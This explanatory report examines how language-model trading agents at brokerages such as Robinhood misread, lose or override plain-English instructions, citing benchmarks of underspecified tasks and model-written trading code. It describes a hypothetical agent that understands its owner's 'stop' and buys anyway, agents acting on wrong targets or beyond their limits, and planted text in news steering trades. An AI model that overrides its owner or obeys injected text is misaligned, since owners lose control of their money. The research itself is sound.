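# How language-model agents misread plain-English instructions in volatile financial markets

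## What happens between a plain-English instruction and a trade?

A trading agent is a language model with access to a brokerage account. The model itself only writes text, so it uses software tools to look up share prices, check the cash balance, and place or cancel orders. Its owner directs it in ordinary English. Computer programs have traded on their owners' behalf for decades, but a programmer had to write their rules in code and decide what each rule meant while writing it. An agent gets its rules as English sentences, which the model has to interpret. If an instruction applies for weeks, the model may have to interpret it again every time it checks the market.

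An unwanted trade can happen because the agent misinterpreted an instruction, but also because a message arrived too late, a message had dropped out of the text the model was reading, or a number was wrong. All of these look identical on an account statement. Brokers that offer these agents warn that the agents can misinterpret instructions, and a customer who finds an unwanted trade will probably assume this is what happened, sometimes correctly.

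### How far the products have spread

Robinhood, a US brokerage, opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026. Its launch announcement (Robinhood, 2026) offered customers a separate account where the agent could trade only with money they moved into it, and at first only in stocks. Customers brought their own model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and connected it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI models to outside apps and services. Connecting it took some technical confidence, but by the end of September this was no longer necessary. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get agents inside the app. In the demonstration Roberts described, the user named the agent, picked one of three models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and typed a request.

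Other firms launched products at about the same time. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the brokerage Public began rolling out its agents on 31 March, the crypto exchange Coinbase followed on 11 June, and SoFi launched Composer in late June. These products work in different ways. A later Finder guide describes Composer as a tool that carries out predefined strategies the customer has already reviewed, so no model reinterprets anything when it trades. Accounts of Public's product conflict. Finder says Public keeps its AI inside its own app, while Roberts lists Public among the firms that let customers connect an outside agent.

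Take-up at Robinhood has been quick, from a very small base. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July. Robinhood (2026) reported nearly 100,000 in its second-quarter results at the end of that month, and Robinhood (2026) reported over 150,000 in its September product announcement. By November, Finder put the number at about 200,000, with $1.6 billion traded since the launch. That is still fewer than one customer in a hundred, and the sums are modest. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call, records chief executive Vlad Tenev as saying that these accounts held more than $250 million, or roughly $1,250 per account.

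Roberts wrote that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. These can hardly all be trades, since 30 million trades at $54 each would exceed the entire $1.6 billion in a single day. Most are presumably requests for prices, balances and the like, which would fit the way an agent makes even a small purchase.

### One order, step by step

Roberts gives "Buy $200 of Ford stock" as an example of a simple request. When a customer types it into a chat window, it goes first to the harness, the program that passes text, including the user's messages, to the model and runs the model's tool calls. A customer who connects an outside agent to Robinhood uses another company's harness, such as the Claude desktop program or ChatGPT.

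The harness sends the model those five words as part of a longer text, which typically includes the developer's general instructions, a description of every tool and the conversation so far. All of it has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at one time. *Robinhood Agentic Trading*, a page from PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for such connections, lists Robinhood's tool descriptions at 586 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These load with every request and take up 0.3% of a 200,000-token window, so a new session has plenty of room. A session that has filled up with weeks of old quotes and news may have none, and then the harness has to cut or summarise something.

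After reading this text, the model writes a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the context window for the model to read. One trade usually takes several such rounds. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools that the company offered when agents could trade only stocks. A careful agent trading Ford stock might first have used a search tool to match "Ford" to its ticker symbol, F. It might then have checked whether the stock was open to trading and whether it traded in fractions of a share, and looked up the available cash and the current price. Finally, it might have simulated the order to see any warnings before calling the tool that places the order. Robinhood's page doesn't prescribe this sequence, so a less careful agent could have skipped most of these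 steps.

Even for this small request, the model has to decide things the customer left open. If Ford trades at $12, then $200 buys 16.67 shares, and if fractional shares were unavailable, the agent would have to choose between 16 shares for $192 and 17 for $204. It also has to choose a type of order. A market order buys or sells immediately at the best available price. A limit order trades only at a price the customer sets or better, so it may never be filled. A stop order becomes a market order once the price reaches a set level. The customer didn't specify one, though most people would take the request to mean a market order.

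Whether the customer sees an order before it goes out depends on the settings. For agents inside the Robinhood app, the customer reviews each trade first unless they have switched that step off, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. For outside agents, Finder found that Robinhood was still rolling out approvals in November. A customer can also tell the agent to trade without asking. The approval screen matters because it is the last chance for the customer, who knows what the instruction meant, to check the order.

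The broker cannot check an order against the customer's instruction, because it receives only a ticker, a direction, an amount and an order type. It can verify that the account holds enough cash, that the stock is open to trading and that the order is within any size limit. If the model had matched "Ford" to some other company, an order for $200 of that company's shares would have passed all of these checks. Robinhood says that if a trade looks off, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, but only after the trade has gone through.

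Finally the order reaches the market. If someone takes the other side, it fills, and the customer owns the shares at a definite price. The difference between that price and the one the agent saw when it decided to trade is called slippage, and on $200 of a heavily traded stock it would normally be pennies. The harness then adds the result to the context window, and the model tells the customer what it bought. This report can be wrong if the agent relies only on the broker's acceptance of the order, because a broker can accept an order that has not yet filled.

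### An instruction that runs unattended

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the research systems in this field as a loop: the agent takes in market information, draws on stored experience, reasons, places orders, and then takes in the results. The agent completes this loop once for the Ford order but keeps repeating it for a standing instruction, mostly with nobody watching.

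Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests one such instruction, to buy $100 of a stock with the example ticker ROAR "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". A language model does nothing between requests, so something has to start it each time. Roberts describes a feature, Loops, that runs an agent every morning or continuously overnight, although Robinhood's product page still marked it as coming soon a month later. Customers with an outside agent can set their own harness to start it on a timer. Each time the model runs, the harness has to give it the instruction again, along with updated prices.

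The agent then has to decide what price the 2 per cent drop is measured from. The previous day's close is convenient because Robinhood's quote tool returns it, but "in 1 day" could equally mean the last 24 hours or the time since the morning's opening. Suppose the agent uses the previous close, which was $50, and ROAR drops below $49 at ten in the morning and stays there until the market shuts at four. An agent that checks every five minutes will find the condition true about 72 times. If it counts each check as a separate "time" in "every time", it spends about $7,200, compared with $100 if it counts the day once.

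Nearly everyone would mean the $100, and a capable model would probably interpret the instruction that way. But at the fortieth check, the model also needs a record that it bought at the first, either from notes still in its context window or from the order history. Some cases have no obvious answer. ROAR might recover to $49.50 at noon and fall below $49 again at two, and the customer has not said whether that would count as a second decrease. The customer has also set no cap on the total.

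Most steps in the Ford order were lookups with a right answer, but here the agent has to judge when the condition holds, whether it has already acted on it, and when to stop. Approval also works differently, because the agent may wait hours for the user to approve a trade on their phone while the price moves away. Turning approvals off avoids that delay, but then the only person who knew what the instruction was for no longer checks the trade before it is placed.

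Many requests are looser than the ROAR rule. That rule is an underspecified instruction, one that leaves open something the agent must settle before it can act, but it does name a stock and an amount. Robinhood's launch announcement also describes a hypothetical investor whose agent builds a portfolio of AI or semiconductor companies and regularly shifts it toward "the strongest opportunities". That is a mandate, a standing instruction on how to manage money, with its goals and limits. The customer wants the agent to use judgement, and the difficulty is determining the mandate's scope, the set of actions the user has authorised, expressly or by clear implication. Few people would object if the agent swapped one chipmaker for another, but it is much less clear whether it may put the whole account into a single chipmaker.

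Some designers take part of this judgement away from the model. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, survey systems that place ordinary rule-based code between the model and the market. One of them applies spending limits, a cooling-off period between trades and a ceiling on slippage before it releases any order. A one-day cooling-off period would limit ROAR to a single purchase however the model interpreted "every time". Other systems don't send orders until someone enables that step. By default, the software described in FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* does everything except send the orders, so a customer can see what the agent would have done. Hua and colleagues add that most of the evidence on this stage of trading comes from dry runs, replays and tests on past prices. Such tests can show whether an agent writes the right order, but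 they are much weaker evidence of what the order would have cost, because a simulated order fills at whatever price the simulation assumes.

A standing instruction may also stay in force after market conditions have changed from those its author had in mind. Volatility is the size of a price's swings over a given period. A regime is a stretch of time in which a market behaves in a broadly stable way, such as a calm rise or a crash. Market stress is a period of sharp price moves, high volatility and few willing buyers or sellers at nearby prices. Slippage of pennies in a calm month can become a real cost under stress, because the next willing seller may be asking much more. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. An agent tested only in quiet months undergoes such a shift when prices collapse, and its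 earlier record may be a poor guide to what it does next.

### Five failures that look alike

Suppose an agent has been buying $200 of Ford stock every morning, and its owner writes, "That's enough Ford for now." Another $200 purchase then appears in the account. This could have happened in at least five ways.

| Failure | What it is | How the purchase came about |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The agent has the instruction before it and acts on a meaning the user did not intend | The model took "for now" to mean today, and started again the next morning |
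| Lost instruction | The instruction is no longer in the text the model reads | The harness shortened a long session, and the message dropped out |
| Late instruction | The instruction reaches the model only after the action the user wanted to prevent | The agent was in the middle of a task, and the harness held the message until the order had gone |
| Overridden instruction | The model represents the instruction correctly and acts against it | The model wrote that the owner wanted to stop, then that the price was too low to pass up, and bought |
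| Execution slip | The model has the intent right, but a figure, balance or tool argument is wrong | The model tried to cancel the morning's open order, gave the wrong order number, and the order filled |

The owner sees the same line on the statement each time and will naturally try to write more clearly. Clearer wording would help with the misreading, as would a question from the agent before it resumed buying. Neither clearer wording nor a better model would help with a lost instruction, because no model can follow a message it doesn't receive. The fix is for the harness to store the instruction outside the conversation and give it to the model again each time it runs.

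An agent may not read a typed "stop" in time, so users need a way to stop it that does not go through the agent. Robinhood's app has a button that disconnects the agent, though it cannot undo an order that has already filled. The best remedy for numerical errors is usually ordinary code that checks each order before it is sent. Hua and colleagues describe a system that requires every stage to produce output in a fixed format and blocks anything that breaks a safety rule. They note that such strict checks may also block useful actions that do not fit the format.

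The overridden instruction is the most troubling of the five, because the message arrived in time and the model understood it. Clearer wording would do little to prevent this. The remaining options are to train the model differently or to set limits in code that the model cannot change. Ordinary limits would not have caught this purchase, though, because it was for $200 of Ford, the same as the agent's earlier purchases. Only a rule that named Ford would have blocked it.

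The customer's message and the resulting trade aren't enough to tell the five failures apart, because they differ in the same way in every row of the table. An investigator would need the text in the context window when the model acted, the time each message reached the model, the tool calls it wrote, and any reasoning it recorded. Failures can also combine. For example, an agent that has lost a spending limit may then guess a new one, so the resulting trade has two causes.

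A bad forecast is one of two other kinds of trouble that fall outside the list. If the agent buys $200 of Ford on request and the shares fall by a tenth the next day, the owner has lost $20 even though the agent followed the instruction. With a mandate, a bad forecast is harder to tell apart from a misreading, because choosing the stocks was the agent's job. A fair test is whether the owner, shown the order before anyone knew what the price would do, would have agreed that it was the sort of thing they asked for. If so, the loss came from a poor investment rather than a misread instruction.

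The other is manipulation by an outsider. Agents read news, social media and web pages, where someone can plant text that a model mistakes for a command, or a false report that makes a sale look urgent. Finder cites an academic review that found trading agents vulnerable to manipulated or unverified sources. The unwanted trade may look like a misreading of the owner's instruction, but it comes from someone else's text. The defence is to control which sources the agent reads and what it may do in response.

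## Why do models guess when an instruction is incomplete?

An agent has to fill gaps in almost every instruction, even one that looks complete to the person who wrote it. The customer who asked for $200 of Ford stock left out the order type, and the customer with the ROAR rule left out the price to measure a fall from. Neither was careless, because spelling out every condition would take longer than placing the trade by hand, and most of the conditions would never matter.

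According to *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), a request that is underspecified in one context can be clear in another. For example, "Sell the Ford" is clear if the account holds only Ford shares, but unclear if it also holds a Ford bond.

### How people fill the gaps

People leave things out because they expect the listener to supply them. A broker and a long-standing client both know when the market closes, that the client retires next year, and that the client sold in a panic during the last crash. Linguists call this shared knowledge common ground. The listener also works out what the speaker means beyond the words, which linguists call pragmatic inference. If a client who owns a single stock phones during a bad week and says "get me out", the broker understands that the client wants to sell all of that stock, though the client named neither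 the stock nor the amount.

When the broker can't infer what is missing, they can ask. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) describes clarifying questions as one of the ordinary ways speakers build common ground and prevent misunderstandings.

Even so, people don't always fill a gap the same way. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) collects ambiguous questions about company filings. One asks for Meta's operating income, which was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. Each question has a default reading, the one a non-expert would probably assume. Human annotators who saw only the question and the relevant passage chose that reading 66% of the time.

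Brokers therefore don't rely entirely on inference to decide how much discretion they have. A held order obliges the broker to execute promptly at the best available price, and retail market orders are normally held. A not held order lets the broker choose the time and price, and the client cannot hold the broker responsible for missing a better price. An investor selling 500,000 shares might prefer a not held order, because selling them all at once would push the price down.

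With a not held order, the customer still chooses the stock, the amount and whether to buy or sell. FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, requires a broker to get the customer's written authority before making those choices (Rule 3260). Plain-English instructions to an agent don't carry these labels. "Buy $5,000 of Ford" resembles a held order, "buy $5,000 of Ford at a good moment today" resembles a not held one, and "put $5,000 into something solid" leaves the choice of investment to the agent. The agent has to infer from the wording how much the customer meant to delegate.

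### Three readings of "cut my risk"

Suppose a customer has a $100,000 portfolio, with $60,000 in a fund that tracks the whole stock market, $30,000 in one chipmaker and $10,000 in cash. The customer types "cut my risk". At least three readings are reasonable, and each produces different orders.

| What the customer might mean | Orders | Loss if the fund then falls 20% and the chipmaker 40% |
|---|---|---|
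| Own less in stocks | Sell $30,000 of the fund and $15,000 of the chipmaker, and keep the cash | $12,000 |
| Depend less on one company | Sell $20,000 of the chipmaker and buy $20,000 of the fund | $20,000 |
| Limit the loss on each holding | Sell nothing now, and place stop orders 10% below current prices | $9,000 if both orders fill at the stop price, and more if prices jump past it |

The untouched portfolio would lose $24,000, so all three sets of orders cut risk. But a customer worried only about the chipmaker would be annoyed to find half their stocks sold, possibly with a tax bill, and one who wanted to own less in stocks would be just as annoyed to find $90,000 still invested. The agent also has to invent numbers whichever reading it picks, since the customer never mentioned selling half or a 10% stop.

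Context can show which reading the customer meant. If they had asked the day before whether it was foolish to hold so much of one company, the second reading would be the obvious one. Without such a clue, a human broker with no written authority would have to call the customer back.

### What agents do with a vague instruction

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from software operations. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench, a test of agents that maintain code, servers and similar systems. Each of its 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code project or restarting a service, is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

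For each task, the researchers kept the system, the tools and the correct action the same and varied only the wording. They expressed the intent in four ways, from explicit to vague, and identified the target in four ways, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects. They also placed the action either on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. This produced 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all.

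The study ran these prompts on five combinations of model and harness, with the approval step switched off. A program then compared the system's state before and after each run. It counted a run as a safe success only if the agent had taken the intended action on the intended object and changed nothing else.

| What the wording changed | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe successes among those runs | Wrong target among those runs |
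|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, from explicit to vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Target, from unique to vague | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Possible damage, from contained to widespread | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

Vague wording made the agents act a little less often and much less accurately. A vague target did far more harm than a vague intent. If only one object fits the description, an agent can often work out what the user wants done to it, but if several fit, nothing in the system shows which one the user meant.

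In all five combinations, the agents hardly reacted to how much damage an action could do, though this comparison had only two levels and was a weaker test than the other two. Across the whole benchmark, agents acted on a wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

How often the agents asked a question depended on both the model and the harness. In OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask the user a question, but they did not test this by adding or removing a tool for asking questions.

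The extra questions did not reduce mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini acted on a wrong object or went too far in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, but it succeeded safely in fewer runs in Codex, 15.5% against 25.3%. The extra questions seem to have been about tasks it could have done correctly, rather than those it was going to get wrong.

Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer. Vaguer intent had a less regular effect. With Haiku in the Claude Code harness, the rate of asking rose from 30.2% to 63.1%, then dropped to 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that finds three old branches can ask which one the user means, but an agent given a very vague purpose has no obvious question to ask.

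The pattern probably applies to trading better than the percentages do. A brokerage account also contains lists of similar objects, such as positions and open orders, so "sell the losing one" can fit several of them. Some brokerage customers also switch off the approval step. But none of the wording changes removed an amount or a time, which customers often leave out of trading instructions. Each task also had only one correct action, while an instruction like "cut my risk" has several acceptable ones. The next section covers tests on trading instructions, which are a better guide to error rates.

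More recent models still seldom ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, in four harnesses on general computer tasks with missing or unclear information. In three of the harnesses, the agents asked in only 8.5% to 10.7% of these runs.

Unclear limits were especially risky because they did not stop the agents from finishing tasks. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of tasks and respected the limits in 98.7% of runs. When the researchers made the limits ambiguous, agents still completed 72.3% of tasks, but compliance fell to 46.6%. When they removed the limits, completion was 77.5% and compliance was 4.7%. The 4.7% partly reflects the test's design, since an agent can hardly obey a restriction it has no way of knowing about. But the same thing can happen to a customer who never mentions that some inherited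 shares are not for sale, and the customer will see a finished job whether or not the agent sold them.

### Where the guessing comes from

Failing to notice that something is missing is only part of why models guess. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on general-knowledge questions. Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether each one was ambiguous, although they also flagged many clear ones. When they were just given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

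Agents vary more in whether they notice a gap in their instructions. *Ambig-DS* (2026), which tested data-science agents, found that they acknowledged an unclear prediction target in their working in 0% to 64% of runs, depending on the model. Some models miss the problem, while others notice it but continue anyway.

One proposed reason models guess instead of asking is that training rewards finished answers. After learning from example answers, chat models usually go through preference training, in which people or another model compare two answers and the chat model is trained to favour the better one. Shaikh and colleagues measured a small model at intervals during both stages. Training on example answers made no clear difference, but with more preference training, the model's use of clarifying questions matched people's less closely in the same conversations. In the preference data, 13.8%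 of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The model dates from 2023, and newer training may differ.

Later experiments show that changing the rewards can make agents ask more questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewarded an agent for finishing tasks and following the user's preferences about interaction. They added a small bonus for questions the user could answer easily and penalties for questions that wasted the user's time. The share of runs in which the agent asked a question rose from 50% to 100% on vague coding tasks and stayed low on precise ones. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that a trained agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions.

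The same work gives weaker support to the claim that rewarding success alone suppresses good questions. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only success, the interaction-quality score fell from 43.7 to 42.5 on the coding task but rose by two points on a web-research task. Telling a model to ask may not be enough either. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models given only a prompt asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

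Another proposed cause is that models learn default readings from common cases. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, left requirements out of prompts and checked whether models met them anyway. The models reliably met 41.1% of the omitted requirements overall and 70.7% of those about format, such as opening with a summary, but just 22.9% of those that apply only in particular circumstances. Many of the unstated limits on a trading instruction are conditional in this way, such as "unless the price has just collapsed".

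Updating a model can also change its defaults, even if the customer's instruction stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that performance was almost twice as likely to drop sharply on unstated requirements as on stated ones. A standing instruction that worked for months could therefore produce different trades after an update.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models fall back on defaults. The researchers replaced the user's task with "xxxx" partway through, left everything else in place and told the models they could ask questions. On a simulated shopping site, GPT-5.6-Sol took another action in 94.6% of responses, though it could not know what the user wanted to buy. In a simulated household, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation made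 the next step obvious and in 28.9% when it did not.

The "xxxx" result shows that the situation alone can prompt an action, although no customer would type that instruction. Liu and colleagues also found that further training on examples of completed tasks made smaller models more likely to repeat an old action after the task had changed. In a brokerage account, a falling position and an available sell order might similarly prompt a model to sell, although nobody in this work tested that.

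A third possible cause is that the harness makes asking awkward. An order tool has fields the model must fill, such as the quantity, and filling one is easier than stopping. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier test in which agents tended to make up missing tool inputs instead of asking for them. The Codex-5.1-mini comparison supports a harness effect. So do the results from Huang and colleagues, though much of the variation between their harnesses comes from the fourth, NullClaw, which produced questions in 26.6% of runs.

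The harness can't be the whole explanation, because *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models usually went straight to a tool call even when they were free to reply in conversation. Training has the most direct support of the three causes, since changing the reward changed how often the same model asked a clarifying question.

### When is a question worth asking?

Asking about everything would make an agent useless. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, state the usual principle: an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of getting it. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask when

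*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *c* is the cost of asking, including any delay.

Suppose a customer says "cut my risk" in a calm market. As an illustration, if the agent's preferred reading has a 40% chance of being wrong and correcting the trades would cost $500, guessing has an expected cost of $200. If the time and delay of a question are worth $20 to the customer, the agent should ask. For the Ford order, choosing between 16 and 17 shares might have a 50% chance of being wrong, but a mistake would cost the customer perhaps a dollar, so the agent should pick one and mention it.

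This version assumes that a question always removes the error. If the chance of a mistake after asking is *q*, the rule becomes (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*. The agent has to ask a question the user can answer. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026) gives an example from a block-building game, where a correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question deducts 5. Guessing the number of blocks works about 65% of the time, for an average of 3 points. A question that always led to the right answer would yield 5. But vague questions, such as "How many blocks should the stack have?", got a wrong answer 23% of the time, because the other player could not tell which stack was meant. At that rate, asking yields an average of 0.4 points, which is worse than guessing.

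The agent also has to use the user's reply. Wang and colleagues let models ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. The models usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity, but the best one on the full set answered only 28.9% of the test questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the intended reading directly, every model tested this way scored above 90%. The researchers had removed test questions that a model often got right without help, so the remaining ones were harder than ordinary questions. Still, an agent that asks a sensible question about "cut my risk" may not place the right orders afterwards.

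Market stress raises both the cost of guessing and the cost of asking. Suppose prices are now moving so fast that a wrong set of trades would cost $4,000. With the same 40% chance of error, guessing has an expected cost of $1,600. Asking costs more because, until the customer replies, the portfolio keeps the risk they wanted to cut. If the customer answers within a minute, the delay might cost $100, and the agent should ask. If the customer is asleep and the delay would cost $2,500, the agent should act on its best guess.

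The rule also requires agents to estimate the burden of asking and the harm of a mistake, and they may not weigh the two evenly. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks with different notes about the user. It asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting to help and 124 when told the user was very busy and should not be disturbed over minor details. It asked less when questions would be more of a burden, but the agents in UnderSpecBench hardly changed their behavior when a mistake would do more harm. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. If trading agents behave the same way, one that knows its owner is busy may keep guessing even as the possible losses grow.

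An agent can sometimes act on part of an instruction and ask about the rest. It could sell $15,000 of the chipmaker, for example, because the first two readings of "cut my risk" both require it. A customer who wanted only stop orders would still object to the sale. The customer can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand what the agent should do if a question goes unanswered for, say, ten minutes.

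## How accurately do models turn trading instructions into orders and code?

Even when an instruction leaves nothing out, the model has to translate it into something that trading software can run. For a single purchase, the model fills in a few fields of an order. For a standing instruction like the ROAR rule, the agent can either reread the English at every check or write a program once that does the trading. A program prevents the model from interpreting "every time" differently from one day to the next, but it also repeats any mistake it contains.

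### Code that runs but trades wrongly

*MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) tested whether trading programs written by language models do what the trader described. A generator first assembled 800 programs to serve as the correct answers, using standard parts such as a buy signal, a rule for how much to buy and one to three rules for limiting losses. A language model then described each program in a slangy message like one trader might send another, typically about 96 words long. Automatic checks required every number in the program to appear in the message.

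The models under test received the message and a guide to the trading software, then wrote their own programs. The researchers ran each model's program and the original on the same two years of 15-minute bitcoin prices and compared what the two did.

They compared behaviour because errors in this kind of code often go unnoticed. A program with the wrong selling rule still trades and produces a plausible chart of profits and losses, whereas one with broken syntax crashes.

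Much of the difficulty is in handling state, the values a program has to store as it runs. "Buy above $100" needs only the current price. "Sell at 5% below what I paid" also needs the entry price, which the program must save when it buys and keep unchanged until it sells. A trailing stop is an exit price that rises with the share price but never falls, so the program has to update it at some steps and not at others. A waiting period needs a clock that starts at the sale and doesn't restart by accident. A mistake in any of these values affects every later decision that depends on it.

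Suppose a customer types, "Buy 10 shares when it closes above $100. Get out if it drops 5%, then wait two days before buying back." The customer means 5% below the price they paid, but the model writes a program that measures the drop from the previous day's close.

| Day | Closing price | What the customer meant | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $102 | Buy | Buys |
| 2 | $99 | Hold | Holds |
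| 3 | $96 | Sell, 5.9% below the price paid | Holds, because the one-day fall is 3.0% |
| 4 | $98 | Wait | Holds |
| 5 | $103 | Wait | Holds |
| 6 | $108 | Buy again | Holds |
| 7 | $112 | Hold | Holds |
| 8 | $106 | Hold, 1.9% below the new price paid | Sells, because the one-day fall is 5.4% |

The program missed the sale on day 3, so it never started the waiting period, never bought again on day 6 and never reset its exit price. By day 8 it was selling shares the customer would have kept. The program made $40, while the customer's rule would have lost $60 on the first trade and been down $20 on the second, so a customer who looked only at the balance would have no reason to complain.

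The error is a misreading if the model interpreted the customer's rule as referring to a one-day drop. If the model interpreted the rule correctly but stored the wrong price, the error is an execution slip, though the trades are the same.

MintEval's main score, ActionMatch, is the share of time steps at which the two programs have the same target position, counting only steps at which at least one of them is in the market. In the example, all eight days count, and the positions match after the close on days 1, 2, 6 and 7, so the score is 0.5. ActionMatch excludes steps with both programs out of the market because matching on them is easy. If both had stayed out for the next 92 days, counting those days would have raised the score to 0.96.

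The score does not depend on profit, so a profitable error still counts as an error. Days 6 and 7 count as agreement even though the customer's rule bought at $108 and the program bought at $102. A stricter companion score, which counts only complete trades that begin and end at the same steps, would be zero here.

The researchers called a program a silent failure if it ran but had an ActionMatch below 0.9. They tested their most capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 of the 800 tasks. These are the results for four of the five models on those tasks:

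| Model | Average ActionMatch of programs that ran | Identical behaviour throughout | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.889 | 57.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.575 | 8.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.420 | 4.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.181 | 0.5% | 61.5% |

Qwen has fewer silent failures than Haiku only because more than a third of its programs didn't run. The 0.9 cut-off is a convention, and the totals depend on it. On the full set of tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's silent failures rise from 65.5% at a cut-off of 0.8 to 84.0% at 0.99.

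Most of these errors probably arose when the models wrote the code, not when they read the instructions. In a second version of the test, which did not include Opus 5.5, the models also received a menu of the standard parts and had to state which ones the message described. GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku and the larger Qwen model got about 94% of the details right. Yet across all the models, 79.2% of the programs that ran and came with a perfectly correct reading still scored below 0.9. Asking the model to repeat the strategy back in plain English, a common check, would therefore miss many of these errors, because the English would be correct.

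In some of the silent failures the researchers inspected, the program reset the stop to the current price at every step, much like the error in the example. In others, the program was supposed to buy when the price rose above its recent high, but it included the current price in that high, so it could never buy.

Weaker models had more trouble when a program had to rely on a stored value for a long time. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.674 on the fifth of tasks that relied on a stored value for the shortest time and 0.473 on the fifth that did so for the longest. Other features of the programs explain part of this decline. Opus 5.5 showed no decline, so having to rely on stored values for longer doesn't explain its remaining errors.

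Having another model read the code didn't help either. The researchers gave the programs to Claude Sonnet 4 with the judging prompt from QuantCode-Bench, an earlier test built on 400 real strategy descriptions. Sonnet 4 approved all the programs it judged, including 55 silent failures by Opus 5.5 and 120 by GPT-5.4-mini, except for seven that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong description. It could tell when a program implemented a different strategy, but it missed mistakes in programs that attempted the right one. A newer judge might do better.

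Real customers' results could be better or worse than these. A language model wrote the messages, which may make them easier for other models to follow than a real trader's, and some messages may still have been ambiguous. Opus 5.5 helped write the library of parts and the guide, which may have favoured it. No one has yet measured how often professional programmers would make the same mistakes.

### Filling in a single order

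An order should be easier for a model to get right than a strategy because it has no state to maintain. *Can Large Language Models Effectively Process and Execute Financial Trading Instructions?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from that year, including GPT-4o, on 500 short messages. GPT-4o drafted the messages and people corrected them. The researchers added hesitations, slang and a mixture of Chinese and English to some, and cut others into fragments of about ten words, so that details were missing. The models had to return the ticker, direction, quantity, order type and price, and ask for any missing details.

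The journal version of the study (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models produced correctly formatted output for about 80% to 99% of messages and asked a follow-up question in about 90% to 100% of incomplete cases. But only about 6% to 14% of messages led to a fully correct result, and roughly 70% to 80% of the follow-up questions were unnecessary.

These models asked too many questions, unlike the agents in the previous section, which rarely asked any. One likely reason is that asking was an explicit part of this task. In one example, a user wanted to sell 200 shares of Tencent at $500 each. Naming a price makes this a limit order, but the model recorded a market order and then asked which type the user wanted. The question was needless, though it gave the user a chance to correct the record. A harness that sent the order as recorded would have sold the shares at whatever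 price buyers were offering.

The very low accuracy is hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. The 2024 version of the paper reports that one model, Yi-large, produced usable output for 87.5% of messages. Of those outputs, it lists 14.3% as missing something and 82.9% as correct, which leaves 17.1% incorrect. Even if no output was both incomplete and incorrect, about 60% of messages should have come out right, but the reported accuracy is 10%.

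The marking is also inconsistent. One message says the user will buy 100 shares of Kweichow Moutai "while the current stock price is reasonable". Kang and colleagues treat this as a complete market order in one place and as an order with a missing price in another. Models also lost marks for formatting, such as writing the word "NULL" where the software needed an empty value. The confusion between order types is a real risk for customers, but the 6% to 14% range is weak evidence of how often a current agent would get an order wrong.

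### Transactions on Ethereum

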